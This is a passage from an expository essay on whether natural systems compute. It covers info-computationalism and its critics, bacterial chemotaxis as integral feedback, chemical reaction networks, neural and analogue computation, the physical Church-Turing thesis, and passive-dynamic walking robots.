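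The mathematics is also unfinished. Andrée Ehresmann, a mathematician who commented sympathetically on the same article, models the brain as a network of regulators that each work at their own pace and may interfere with one another. She argues that a single regulator's step is computable in Turing's sense but the whole network's behaviour is not, and she says she knows of no mathematical model for this kind of natural computation. Dodig-Crnkovic welcomed Ehresmann's work as the way forward but acknowledged that info-computationalism is still far from modelling autopoietic systems in detail.

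### Do single cells have cognition?

Dodig-Crnkovic thinks that cognitive scientists have concentrated too much on brains. In *Natural Computational Architectures for Cognitive Info-Communication* (2021), she quotes the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues, who report sensing, memory, decision making, learning and anticipation in organisms without neurons. In *Exploring Cognition through Morphological Info-Computational Framework* (2024), she gives the example of quorum sensing, in which bacteria release signal molecules and respond to their concentration, so that a population can change its behaviour once it is large enough. She calls this a form of social cognition. She also ascribes memory to plants, because past events leave traces in their structure that affect what they do next.

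Biologists agree on many of these facts but disagree about what to call them. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, which cells clearly have. Their opponents think cognition starts only at some threshold, such as having a nervous system or the ability to represent things, and warn that a looser definition would include anything that organises itself or responds. Solé and colleagues would rather settle the matter by testing where the methods of the behavioural sciences help in studying cells. This seems a good way to find out what cells can do, but someone who thinks cognition requires representation could accept every result and still deny that cells have cognition.

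Their discussion of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* shows how far apart "solves a problem" and "computes" can be. The mould is a single giant cell that grows as a network of tubes. If experimenters put it in a maze with food, it comes to link the food by short routes. Solé and colleagues describe the process as minimising a total cost, to which each tube contributes

½ × (L / D) × Q²

where L is the tube's length, D is how easily it conducts fluid and Q is the flow through it. The flow into each junction has to equal the flow out, apart from what enters or leaves at the food.

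Suppose two tubes, of lengths 1 and 2, connect the same two pieces of food. Both have D = 1, and together they carry 3 units of flow. The quantity to be minimised is 4.5 if all the flow goes through the short tube and 3.375 if it is split equally. It reaches its minimum of 3 when the short tube carries 2 units and the long one carries 1. The mould then reinforces the tubes that carry more flow. This raises their D, which reduces their contribution to the total for a given flow, and so the short route comes to dominate.

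Electric current divides between two wires in the same proportions, and we can explain this without supposing that the wires work anything out. Solé and colleagues say that the mould does not compute its solution internally "in any representational sense". The solution comes from local growth and a maze that people built. The mould and the wires both compute in the widest sense of the word, but that sense ignores the fact that the mould, unlike the wires, has evolved and has tubes that help to feed it.

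### Digital physics and the quantum version

Info-computationalism is easy to confuse with an older, more specific theory. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested that the universe computes its own behaviour, and Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram later developed similar ideas. They proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton, a lattice of cells that each have a limited number of possible states. At each time step, every cell takes a new state that depends on its neighbours. Motion would only appear smooth, like that of a ball crossing a screen of pixels.

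The weather programs described earlier only approximate the air, but digital physicists claim that at a small enough scale the computational description is exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim conflicts with most mainstream physics, in which many quantities vary continuously, and that there is no direct evidence for it. Its supporters seem to be motivated mainly by a wish that digital computers could describe the world exactly. Quantum effects are also hard to reproduce with a classical automaton. In its favour, the hypothesis is testable in principle.

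Seth Lloyd's version avoids the problem with quantum effects by describing the universe as a quantum computer. Its basic units, called qubits, can be 0, 1 or a blend of the two. This version does not require nature to be discrete. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it can be read as quantum mechanics in new vocabulary. In that case, all the evidence for quantum mechanics supports it, but it predicts nothing new.

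Dodig-Crnkovic cites Lloyd with approval but does not commit herself to a digital universe. In the dialogue with Müller, she says that both discrete and continuous phenomena exist, at different levels of description, and that digital computing is one part of natural computing. Her view would still hold if space turned out to be continuous, while Zuse's would not, but only because she claims less than he does.

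Digital physics would also have solved a problem for limited pancomputationalists, who say that each thing performs only some computations. A scientist can model a brain or a galaxy with large or small cells and long or short time steps, and all these models may fit, so it is unclear which one describes the computation that the brain is performing. If nature had a digital bottom level, the description of that level would take priority over the others. Otherwise, the limited pancomputationalist seems to have to say that the brain performs all the computations these models describe at once. Anderson and Piccinini also object that even in a computer circuit, engineers must ignore much of the causal structure to match physical states with computational ones. If so, computation cannot simply be a thing's causal structure.

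Some digital physicists go beyond physics and say that the world is made of computation, which the physicist John Wheeler summed up as "it from bit". Müller argues that this has an absurd consequence. If a physical process were nothing more than its computation, any two processes with the same computation would be the same physical process, and a computer model of a hurricane would be a hurricane. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who is sympathetic to the idea of a world of qubits but observes that the laws of computation are the same whatever the hardware, so they cannot explain why some kinds of hardware are possible and others are not.

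It is unclear whether this objection applies to Dodig-Crnkovic. In 2009 she and Müller listed, as a principle of info-computationalism, the claim that information and computation are the fundamental entities of physical reality. She accepted six of the seven readings of pancomputationalism that Müller offered her and amended the last. The six included both "the universe is a computer" and the view that something is a computation only in the sense that it is described as one. These are hard to combine, since the first would be a discovery about the universe and the second makes computation depend on how people describe it. By 2023 she was saying that information always needs a physical carrier and that she takes the material world for granted. On this view, a hurricane made of air differs from a simulated one in its carrier, and Müller's objection is much weaker.

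### The exchange with Miłkowski

Miłkowski accepts that cognition is computational and that computation need not follow Turing's model. He disagrees with Dodig-Crnkovic about how much of nature computes. In their 2023 exchange he begins with a general argument about overextended concepts:

1. If a definition of C includes things that are clear examples of non-C, it overextends C.
2. An overextended concept has too wide a definition.
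3. With too wide a definition, nobody can use C to tell cases of C from other cases.

Overextending a concept makes it trivial. For instance, if "cognitive representation" meant any inner cause of behaviour, learning that a behaviour involves a representation would tell us nothing.

Miłkowski does not think this argument is decisive. Before Turing, "computation" meant something people did with numbers, and Turing extended the concept fruitfully despite opposition from philosophers such as Ludwig Wittgenstein. A concept can also apply to everything and still be informative. Every physical event has a location, for example, but it matters a good deal which one. Location would become meaningless only if one could assign any location to any event. Similarly, computation would become trivial if every process performed every computation, as in Putnam's proof about the rock. Miłkowski grants that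 info-computationalists do not say this, and Dodig-Crnkovic agrees that assigning computations so freely would be nonsense.

Miłkowski's main objection is that describing natural processes as computation often adds no explanation. His example of a definite phenomenon that a computational mechanism does explain is a cash machine handing over banknotes when someone inserts a valid card and enters the right PIN. The mechanism also explains what would happen if the PIN were wrong, or why the machine once paid out more notes than the customer had requested. By contrast, the number of socks Miłkowski has lost in his life has causes, but it may not be a phenomenon worth a theory. Many causal processes are like this, so nobody can say what their supposed computations would explain. In other cases one can name the phenomenon, but the computational description just restates what physicists already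 knew.

Like other mechanists, Miłkowski requires that a computational mechanism be able to fail, as the cash machine does when it pays out too much. He appeals to design, in a sense that includes evolution, where others appeal to biological functions. Some process must have selected the mechanism's parts by type, as DNA specifies kinds of protein rather than individual molecules, and that selection must help to explain why the mechanism exists. Nervous systems and calculators meet this requirement, but the universe does not because nothing selected its parts to compute. For wider uses, such as physicists' estimates of the most the universe could compute, he recommends the term "information processing".

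Dodig-Crnkovic replies that a computational description always brings some gain. She compares it to a change of coordinates in mathematics. A problem that is almost impossible to solve using distances along two axes may be easy using an angle and a distance from the centre. Translating physics into computational terms likewise puts it in a form that computers can run. She adds that Miłkowski's argument depends on an outdated idea of computation, modelled on Turing machines and cash machines.

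The second part of this reply is mistaken, since Miłkowski explicitly accepts unconventional computation. His cash machine illustrates what an explanation needs, and a brain or an analogue device could serve as well. The comparison with coordinates is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion than she wants. A change of coordinates is worth making when it solves a particular problem, but it makes many problems harder, and nobody treats a successful change as evidence of what the planets are made of.

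Miłkowski had likened a universal notion of information to the old philosophical notions of truth, goodness and beauty, which supposedly apply to everything. Dodig-Crnkovic answers that information and computation are more like matter and energy. Those are universal too, but they are not trivial, and unlike beauty they have units that physicists agree on.

Miłkowski accepts that there are measures for both pairs, but replies that a unit of energy is not energy and that the numbers used to count apples are not apples. He takes informational structures to be mathematical properties of physical things, so they cannot replace the things. The comparison with energy has another weakness. Energy is a useful universal concept largely because it is conserved. A physicist who knows the height from which a ball was dropped can say that it will not bounce higher than that. The claim that the ball computes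 its own path does not rule out any bounce. Computation in the widest sense would need its own law excluding some changes to be like energy, and neither side of the exchange mentions one.

By the end, the two agree that cognition requires information processing for the adaptive control of behaviour, and that systems without brains can have cognition. Miłkowski is willing to include bacteria, fungi and plants, although he thinks researchers in other fields may have reason to define cognition more narrowly. Both also think that evolution has used the physical form of bodies to compute. But all the examples they agree on are evolved systems with something to control, and none of these examples requires that rocks compute.

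### Brier's objections

Søren Brier studies signs and meaning in living things. In *Phenomenological Computation?*, a commentary on Dodig-Crnkovic's article, Brier objects that nobody has defined natural computing theoretically or put it into practice, and compares this to selling a bear's skin before shooting the bear. The objection is too strong if taken literally, since "information processing" is a definition of sorts. But anyone can check each step of a Turing machine against its table of rules, and nothing comparable exists for the computation that storms, cells and societies supposedly share. Ehresmann's remark about the missing mathematics supports this criticism, even though Ehresmann favours the proposal.

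Brier's second objection is that info-computationalism describes how an agent responds to differences, but not what it is like to be that agent. Brier adds that scientists rely on their own experience and on meaningful talk with others before they can have any theory of information, so the theory cannot treat these as minor by-products.

Dodig-Crnkovic had answered similar criticism in the article. Physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, although no molecule is hot, and she expects experience to emerge from physical processes in a comparable way. She also cites Chalmers's suggestion that information has a physical aspect and an experienced one, which she interprets as what is outside an agent and what is inside it. Brier replies that this evades the question, and he seems to be right. A calculator also has internal states, but being internal does not make them felt. The comparison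 with heat shows that a whole can have properties its parts lack, but it does not show that information processing produces experience.

Brier also objects that Maturana and Varela, whose theory supplies the link between life and cognition, rejected the information-processing view. Dodig-Crnkovic suggests that Maturana was reluctant because "information" then meant symbols, and that the broader concept of information removes the difficulty. Even if that is right, their work supports only the premise that living is a form of cognition, not the premise that all change is computation.

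### What the widest notion explains

Dodig-Crnkovic describes info-computationalism more as a framework for connecting knowledge from different fields than as a new theory, and in the dialogue with Müller she asks readers to judge it by how productive it is. It has some merit by that standard, because it encourages biologists to look for signalling and memory outside the nervous system. She cites work by Levin and two colleagues that uses information theory as an experimental tool to study how signals combine in living tissue.

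But these results depend little on the idea that everything computes. A physicist could in principle trace how light changes a tree's molecules without explaining why the tree responds to the length of the day. The concept of information helps explain this response, because day length predicts frost more reliably than one mild afternoon does. The concept of function also helps, because trees that prepared in time survived. Together, these concepts also help explain error, since a tree that kept growing under a street lamp until the frost killed it would have responded to a misleading signal. This added understanding comes from the features that Miłkowski insists on and that the widest notion of computation leaves out. Adding that the tree's molecules compute their next states by obeying physical laws explains nothing more about the tree, and the same description would apply to a fence post.

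Dodig-Crnkovic includes feelings and emotions in cognition, but to learn something about fear, one would have to say which differences in the body carry information about danger, what the body does with that information, and what would count as a mistake.

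## Continuous, neural and chemical computation

Engineers knew how to compute without symbols long before digital computers existed. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin's brother James Thomson designed a machine that integrated a continuously changing quantity, meaning that it added the quantity up over time. *On the Design of an Analog-Dyadic Converter CRN* (Hemery, 2026) traces a line from this machine to the differential analyser, which linked several integrators, and to Claude Shannon's mathematical model of such machines. These machines represent a number by a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the angle of a shaft, and calculate by changing that quantity.

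Analogue computation, as usually defined, including in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works on variables that can change continuously, using operations such as integration. Its main use is to solve differential equations. Unlike a Turing machine, it needs no alphabet or table of rules. Hormone levels and muscle tension also vary by degrees, so if the processes behind moods and movements compute at all, an analogue computer seems a better model for them than a Turing machine.

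### The leaky integrator

A simple analogue device, the leaky integrator, has one variable x, an input u and a constant τ (the Greek letter tau), which is a length of time:

dx/dt = −x/τ + u

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The input raises x, while x leaks away at a rate proportional to its size, just as water drains faster from a fuller tank.

Suppose that τ is 10 seconds, x starts at 0, and an input of 1 unit per second lasts for 5 seconds. The leaky integrator reaches only 3.9, because some of the input has already drained away, whereas an integrator without a leak would reach 5 and stay there. Ten seconds after the input stops, x has fallen to 1.4, and after thirty seconds it has fallen to 0.2. If the input had continued, x would have levelled off at 10, where the leak balances the input.

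At any moment, x is a weighted total of past inputs. An input from ten seconds ago counts 37% as much as one arriving now, and an input from thirty seconds ago counts 5% as much. The value of x therefore depends on the device's recent history but isn't enough to reconstruct it, because a short, strong input and a long, weak one can leave x at the same value. With a larger τ, past inputs affect x for longer.

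Neuroscientists use this equation as a simple model of a neuron. Incoming signals charge the cell's membrane, the charge leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The same equation also describes a cup of tea on a hotplate, with x as the difference in temperature between the tea and the room. So fitting the equation is not enough to show that something computes. There is a better case for saying that the neuron computes than that the tea does, because other neurons respond to its running total of incoming signals, and a neuron that leaked much too fast would be faulty.

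### How a bacterium compares present and past

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no neurons, but it can move towards food, a behaviour known as chemotaxis. It alternates straight runs with tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that the cell is too small to measure a difference in concentration between its front and back before random motion turns it round. Instead, it compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago. If conditions are improving, it delays the next tumble, so over many runs it drifts towards the food.

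In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), Segall, Block and Berg measured how bacteria compare chemical concentrations over time. They tethered cells and recorded their responses to controlled rises and falls in concentration. The cells gave the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responded to the difference. Mutants with defects in two enzymes, CheR and CheB, responded to the past second but did not make the comparison. After a small, lasting change in concentration, they failed to adapt for up to 12 seconds.

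The enzymes CheR and CheB maintain the cell's memory. According to *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011), receptors in the cell's membrane control a protein called CheA. Active CheA activates a second protein that acts on the motors and so affects tumbling. CheA also activates CheB, which removes small chemical tags (methyl groups) from the receptors, while CheR keeps adding them. An attractive chemical makes CheA less active, so the cell tumbles less. CheB then becomes less active too, so methyl groups build up on the receptors and gradually bring CheA back to its normal activity.

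A simplified model shows how this amounts to a comparison. Let c be the concentration of the chemical, m the level of methyl groups, a the activity of CheA and a₀ its normal activity, all in suitable units:

a = a₀ + m − c

dm/dt = (a₀ − a)/τ

The second equation describes integral feedback. Quanta Magazine (2019) explains that a controller can correct an error according to its size, its accumulated amount or its rate of change, and that only correcting by the accumulated amount guarantees that the error disappears completely. In the model, m keeps changing until a equals a₀, whatever the concentration is.

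If we put the first equation into the second, we get dm/dt = −m/τ + c/τ, which is a leaky integrator with the concentration as its input. So m is a running average of past concentrations, and the shortfall in CheA's activity, c − m, is the present concentration minus that average. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, fitted measurements from single cells with a formula of much the same form and found a τ of about 7.4 seconds. With that value, if the concentration jumps from 10 to 12, the shortfall starts at 2 and falls to 0.7 after 7.4 seconds and to 0.1 after 22. If the concentration instead keeps rising by 0.1 per second, the shortfall settles at 0.74, and the cell tumbles less than usual for as long as the rise continues.

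Earlier experiments had shown that a bacterial cell's adaptation stays precise even when the amounts of its signalling proteins change greatly. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained why by showing that a leading model of the pathway contains integral feedback. They also argued that any mechanism that adapts this robustly must contain integral feedback in some form.

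Bacterial chemotaxis is one of the strongest cases of natural computation without symbols, because we can name the inputs, the outputs and the rule that connects them. We also know what a mistake would be, since a cell that got the comparison backwards would swim away from food. But integral feedback alone is not enough for computation. A toilet cistern has it too, because the valve lets in water while the level is below the mark, and the level adds up the inflow. The cistern's job is to hold water, whereas the methyl groups do nothing for the bacterium except keep the record and adjust the receptors to it. Yi and colleagues suggest that integral feedback may underlie many of the mechanisms that keep the body's conditions steady, and each would need the same examination before we could call it a computation.

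### What chemical reactions can compute

Chemical reactions can compute square roots as well as compare concentrations. Suppose a substance X flows into a container at 5 units per second, and when two molecules of X meet, one of them is destroyed. Meetings happen at a rate proportional to the square of the concentration, so in suitable units dx/dt = 5 − x². The concentration rises if it is 2, falls if it is 3, and settles at about 2.236, the square root of 5. Hemery discusses a similar example.

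A chemical reaction network is a list of substances and the reactions between them. In the standard model, each reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the concentrations of the substances that react. In 2017, François Fages and three colleagues proved in *Strong Turing Completeness of Continuous Chemical Reaction Networks* that these networks can compute every function on the real numbers that a Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine computes such a function by approximating its value to any requested precision. Each function has a network with a finite number of substances, and the input determines their starting concentrations. The concentration of one substance then approaches the answer, while that of another sets an upper limit on the remaining error and falls towards zero. Earlier constructions with continuous concentrations needed a different network for each input,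 but the 2017 construction uses a single network for all inputs to a function (Fages, 2023).

The proof has three main steps:

1. A theorem from 2007, which Fages (2020) restates, says that a real function is Turing-computable if and only if a system of polynomial differential equations computes it. These are equations that only add and multiply their variables. Shannon's model had seemed weaker than a Turing machine because it can only trace out certain smooth curves. The theorem avoids this limit by taking the answer to be the value that a curve approaches, not the curve itself.
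2. Variables in the equations can be negative but concentrations cannot, so the difference between two concentrations represents each variable.
3. Elementary reactions involve at most two molecules at a time. Hemery, Fages and Soliman (2021), in *Compiling Elementary Mathematical Functions into Finite Chemical Reaction Networks*, describe the last step as a transformation of the equations that meets this restriction.

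The theorem is about ideal substances whose concentrations vary smoothly. In a volume of one femtolitre, roughly that of an *E. coli* cell, one extra molecule raises a concentration by about 1.7 nanomoles per litre, so a real concentration cannot get ever closer to a value. The theorem also does not show that any cell contains these networks. Fages and colleagues do compare the networks their method produces with the MAPK network, a natural signalling pathway in cells that turns a graded signal into a nearly on-off response.

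Even in the ideal case, someone has to read the answer. Hemery designed a network that turns a concentration between 0 and 1 into a series of binary digits. In each round, the network compares the concentration with one half and produces a spike of an output substance if it is higher. It then doubles the concentration and subtracts 1 if there was a spike. The correct digits for 0.9 begin 11100110. In a simulation, the network produced 11100101, in which only the first six digits are correct. Each doubling also doubles any earlier error, and the comparison is slow when the concentration is close to one half. Hemery thinks adjusting the reaction rates can make the reading as precise as anyone wants, but leaves the proof as an open question.

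### Whether neurons are digital, analogue or neither

A neuron's spikes are all-or-none events, which is why McCulloch and Pitts could treat them as digits. Piccinini and Bahar reject this treatment in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), and Piccinini restates the case in the Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021). The argument has five steps:

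1. Neural processes are computations in a generic sense, because the frequency and timing of spikes are medium-independent.
2. Digital computation requires strings of digits, which are discrete states that the system can tell apart without ambiguity.
3. Frequency and precise timing are not features of strings of digits, so typical neural signals are not digital.
4. Analogue computation requires continuous signals, but neural signals consist mostly of separate spikes, so they are not analogue either.
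5. Neural computation is therefore *sui generis*, a kind of its own.

An example illustrates the third step. Suppose we divide time into one-millisecond slots and write 1 for each slot that contains a spike and 0 for each that doesn't. If a spike comes a third of a millisecond later, it may stay in its slot, which changes no digits, or cross into the next, which changes two. The receiving neuron has no such slots, and a small delay may have a small effect on it. Piccinini allows that some neural computation may turn out to be digital, or nearly so.

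*Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) disputes the fourth step. It argues that analogue computation depends on how a device represents quantities, not on continuity, since some historical analogue computers worked in discrete steps. In a liquid thermometer, a higher column stands for a higher temperature. On a digital display that reads 39, the 9 is no taller than the 3, and only the shapes and positions of the digits matter. A clock whose second hand jumps from mark to mark is still analogue, because a larger angle stands for more time. Likewise, if a neuron fires faster the harder something presses on the skin, its firing rate is an analogue representation of pressure, even though the spikes are discrete.

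Piccinini accepts Maley's conclusion given Maley's definition of "analogue", so they disagree partly about what the word means. They are even closer on representation. Piccinini holds that neural representations are structural, meaning roughly that a system of internal states varies with the things it represents and can guide behaviour. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are simply analogue ones. If both are right, the brain's representations are analogue in Maley's sense.

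Piccinini thinks that a system can compute without representing anything, whereas Maley thinks that analogue computation essentially involves analogue representation. In *The Physicality of Representation*, Maley (2021) concludes that if neural computation is analogue, Marr's three levels of explanation reduce to two. In a digital computer, the procedure and its symbols form a separate level because we can describe them without mentioning the hardware. In an analogue device such as a thermometer, the height of the liquid is both the physical state and the representation. If the brain is similar, scientists could not work out its procedure first and leave its physical basis for later. Piccinini likewise concludes that psychologists must check the computation that best fits behaviour against what is known about neurons.

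Neither classification is very informative about particular mental states. Navneet Chopra, a reader of Piccinini's post, asked how the transformations of neural signals differ between anger and fear. Piccinini replied that mathematical theories describe neural computations in detail, but he did not say what those theories imply about these two emotions.

### Whether continuous systems can exceed Turing machines

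Some defenders of analogue and neural computation have hoped that it can do things no Turing machine can. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied neural networks whose connection strengths, or weights, can be any real number. A real number has infinitely many binary digits, which could record, for example, which Turing machines eventually stop. No Turing machine can compute this, but a network with that number as a weight could look it up. With suitable weights, such networks can compute every function on strings of 0s and 1s.

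The result is mathematically correct, but it depends on a weight that nobody could build or read. To get the hundredth digit right, someone would have to set the weight to within about 10⁻³⁰. If the weight were a voltage of around one volt, the random motion of electrons would hide a difference that small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that whoever set the weight would already need the answers that the network was supposed to supply. Without such weights, any recurrent network (one with feedback) that has a finite number of units and a foreseeable practical use is no more powerful than a finite-state automaton. It would need unlimited memory to match a Turing machine.

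So the extra power comes from the infinite information in the weight, not from continuity. Ordinary analogue computers also use continuous variables, but they need only approximate values. The 2007 theorem about polynomial differential equations supports this, since those equations are fully continuous yet compute exactly what Turing machines do.

These networks bear on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which extends the original thesis from clerks to physical systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a bold version from a modest one. According to the bold version, a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process does. Radioactive decay probably refutes this. We could write 1 for each second in which an atom in a sample decays and 0 for every other second. If the decay is truly random and the sequence never ends, almost certainly no Turing machine can produce it. But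 the sample isn't computing the sequence in any useful sense, because nobody can use it to answer a chosen question or repeat the run to check the answer.

The modest version covers only processes that people could use to compute. The inputs and outputs must be readable, a rule specified independently of the process must connect them, and users must be able to choose the input and repeat the process. The device must also be buildable and reliable. According to this version, every function that a physical system can compute under these conditions is Turing-computable. There is no known counterexample. In one proposed counterexample, a computer runs for ever near a rotating black hole while its user reaches the end of that infinite time in a finite time, but the computer would eventually break down.

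*Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) recommends stating the Church-Turing thesis separately for each physical theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates why with a machine that keeps building smaller and faster copies of itself and so finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. This machine seems to be consistent with Newton's mechanics, but atoms make it impossible. The physicist David Deutsch went further and said that physics alone determines what computers can compute. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* replies that physics determines which sequences of states are possible, but that a theory of computing machines also has to consider mathematics, which Deutsch neglects.

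Like the original thesis, the modest version does not imply that the brain computes. But if it is true, the brain cannot compute any function on strings of symbols that a Turing machine cannot. The case for natural computation therefore has to rest on how natural systems compute, not on functions that only they can compute.

### Time, energy, noise and material

The theory of Turing machines counts steps, regardless of whether each takes a nanosecond or a year. But duration is part of what living things compute, because they need their answers in time. An estimate of where a ball will land is useless once it has landed, and a bacterium with a τ of an hour would compare its surroundings with places it had left long ago.

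But seconds are a poor measure of the work in an analogue computation, because one can speed up any differential equation on paper by multiplying all its rates. In 2016, Bournez and two colleagues proposed a better measure, the length of the path that the variables trace out, which reflects both the time taken and the size of the quantities. Fages reports their theorem that a Turing machine can compute a function efficiently exactly when polynomial differential equations can compute it along a reasonably short path. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and the path length must obey a similar limit.

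Computing also takes energy. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* credits the physicist Rolf Landauer with emphasising that computations are physical processes and subject to the laws of physics. In 1961, Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a memory cell could hold either a 0 or a 1 and a machine resets it to 0, the cell no longer shows which it held, and that difference has to pass into the surroundings as heat. In principle, a computer that never discards information could avoid the cost. Landauer's limit does not distinguish computers from other things, because it applies to any system that loses a difference in this way. It does show that forgetting, which costs nothing in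 the abstract theory, has a physical price.

Noise affects a bacterium more than an ideal machine. Food molecules reach the cell at random moments, which limits how accurately any cell could measure their concentration. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated this physical limit and argued that bacteria come close to it. Mattingly and colleagues found that, in shallow gradients, only about 1% of the information that arriving molecules carry about changes in concentration reaches CheA. The rest is lost to noise inside the cell. A typical cell receives about 0.01 bits per second when the concentration changes over a distance of about a centimetre. The simplified equations above leave out noise, so they describe the pathway's average behaviour much better than one cell's behaviour on one run.

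This may not harm the cell much. Endres reports that in simulations, an ideal cell that used all the available information drifted towards the food only a few times faster. Other researchers have proposed that internal noise helps bacteria explore by producing occasional very long runs, which would be useful where food is patchy. If so, the same fluctuation may cause an error in measuring one gradient and also help the cell find the next. We cannot say whether the cell has miscomputed until we know which task the fluctuation serves.

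Material matters because an analogue device often uses a physical property that a digital engineer would try to suppress. Charge leakage is a nuisance in a memory chip, which has to keep restoring its stored digits. A leaky integrator uses leakage to reduce the influence of past inputs, and the leakage rate determines how quickly that influence fades.

### Attempts at a formal theory

Digital computing has a general theory that applies whatever the hardware, but no equally general theory covers tanks, cells and neurons. Dominic Horsman, Susan Stepney and two colleagues made an influential attempt at one in *When does a physical system compute?* (2014). They started from how people use a device. Someone represents a problem in the device's physical state, lets the device run, and reads the final state as the answer. As *An Atemporal Model of Physical Complexity* (2018) summarises their condition,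 the user must be able to represent how the system works and must have a sufficiently correct theory of its behaviour. For example, someone computing with colliding billiard balls can rely on Newton's mechanics, which is accurate enough for the purpose.

This condition separates computing from experimenting. A physicist who is still testing a theory of the balls cannot yet trust them to give the right answer to a sum. But the condition is hard to apply to nature, because *E. coli* has no theory of its receptors. A defender of natural computation would have to explain what takes the place of the user. The obvious candidate is evolution, which has shaped the pathway so that its states reliably track concentration.

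Herbert Jaeger surveyed the mathematical options in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020). In digital theory, programming languages and abstract machines fall into a hierarchy in which the higher ones can simulate all the lower ones, and logics have a similar ranking. Jaeger found that non-digital models handle the same themes in significantly different ways. In 2023, Jaeger, Beatriz Noheda and Wilfred van der Wiel proposed a strategy for a new theory and a specific version called fluent computing. They start from what someone can measure in a physical system and describe computing as giving structure to processes, whereas Turing started from symbolic reasoning and worked down to a machine. Their aim is to help engineers build computers from unconventional materials, so the theory does not have to decide which natural processes already compute.

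*Physical Computing* (2022) examines what constraints enable a physical system to compute, using category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another and combine. This approach suits living systems in one respect, since cells and brains consist of interacting parts. Hemery's 2026 work covers only one medium, but it specifies the reactions, rates and sources of error in enough detail for a chemist to see where the computation would fail.

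## How bodies contribute to behaviour, and whether that is computing

Some roboticists think that a body can compute just by having the right shape and materials, which they call morphological computation. *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition*, by Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez, presented the idea as a corrective to research that had concentrated on controllers and nervous systems. The usual definition of morphological computation, from a book by Pfeifer and Josh Bongard, is work the body does that the brain would otherwise have to do.

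Müller and Hoffmann point out in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017) that this definition is ambiguous. A good body might reduce the computing a task requires, or it might do some of the computing itself. A shallow bowl stops a marble from rolling off a table without any cameras or motors, but that doesn't mean the bowl computes the marble's position.

### Machines that walk downhill

In the late 1980s Tad McGeer built machines that could walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or controllers. The legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy lost each time a foot hits the ground. If the leg lengths, weights and foot shapes are right, small disturbances die away over the next few steps. McGeer's best-known machine had two pairs of legs so that it couldn't fall sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse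 and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such machine that had knees and could walk on only two legs.

McGeer was imitating the Wright brothers, who mastered gliders before they added an engine. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes the next stage, three robots from Cornell, Delft and MIT that walk on level ground using a little power instead of a slope. To compare walkers of different sizes, Collins and colleagues divided energy use by weight times distance travelled. The Cornell robot weighs about 127 newtons (13 kilograms) and uses 11 watts to walk at 0.4 metres per second. It therefore uses 27.5 joules per metre, and dividing that by its weight gives about 0.2.

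| Walker | Cost counting all energy | Cost counting only mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | 0.02 or more |
| Honda's Asimo (estimates) | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Asimo uses the conventional approach, in which motors control the angle of every joint at all times. All three of the newer robots need far less mechanical work than Asimo, but only the Cornell robot is also efficient in its total energy use. The Delft robot wastes most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot is light and slow but carries a powerful computer.

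The robots also need very little control. The Cornell robot's program has 68 lines and receives about 20 bits of information per step from its sensors, mostly about its own joints. The MIT robot learned to walk on flat ground in about ten minutes by adjusting 35 numbers, because its body could already nearly walk. Collins and colleagues suggest that steady human walking may need only simple control too. But even when well tuned, the Cornell robot walked on only about 30% of attempts, and uneven ground made it fall. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) report that people walking on rough ground look about 1.5 seconds ahead and choose routes at least five steps in advance, balancing extra distance against changes in height in a way that depends on leg length.

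Some researchers describe the passive walker itself as computing. According to Müller and Hoffmann, Helmut Hauser and colleagues suggested that the body "computes" what is needed for balance. A conventional robot would need a calculation to stay upright, but that doesn't mean the walker performs one. Miłkowski (2018), in *Morphological Computation*, compares the walker with an electronic thermostat. The thermostat's threshold could be a voltage or a level of light in a fibre, as long as the receiver responds correctly. The walker depends on actual weight and gravity, which no signal could replace.

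### The tendons of the finger

Human fingers contain no muscles. Muscles in the palm and forearm straighten them by pulling on a network of tendons that covers the back of each finger. One branch ends on the finger's middle bone and another on the bone at the tip.

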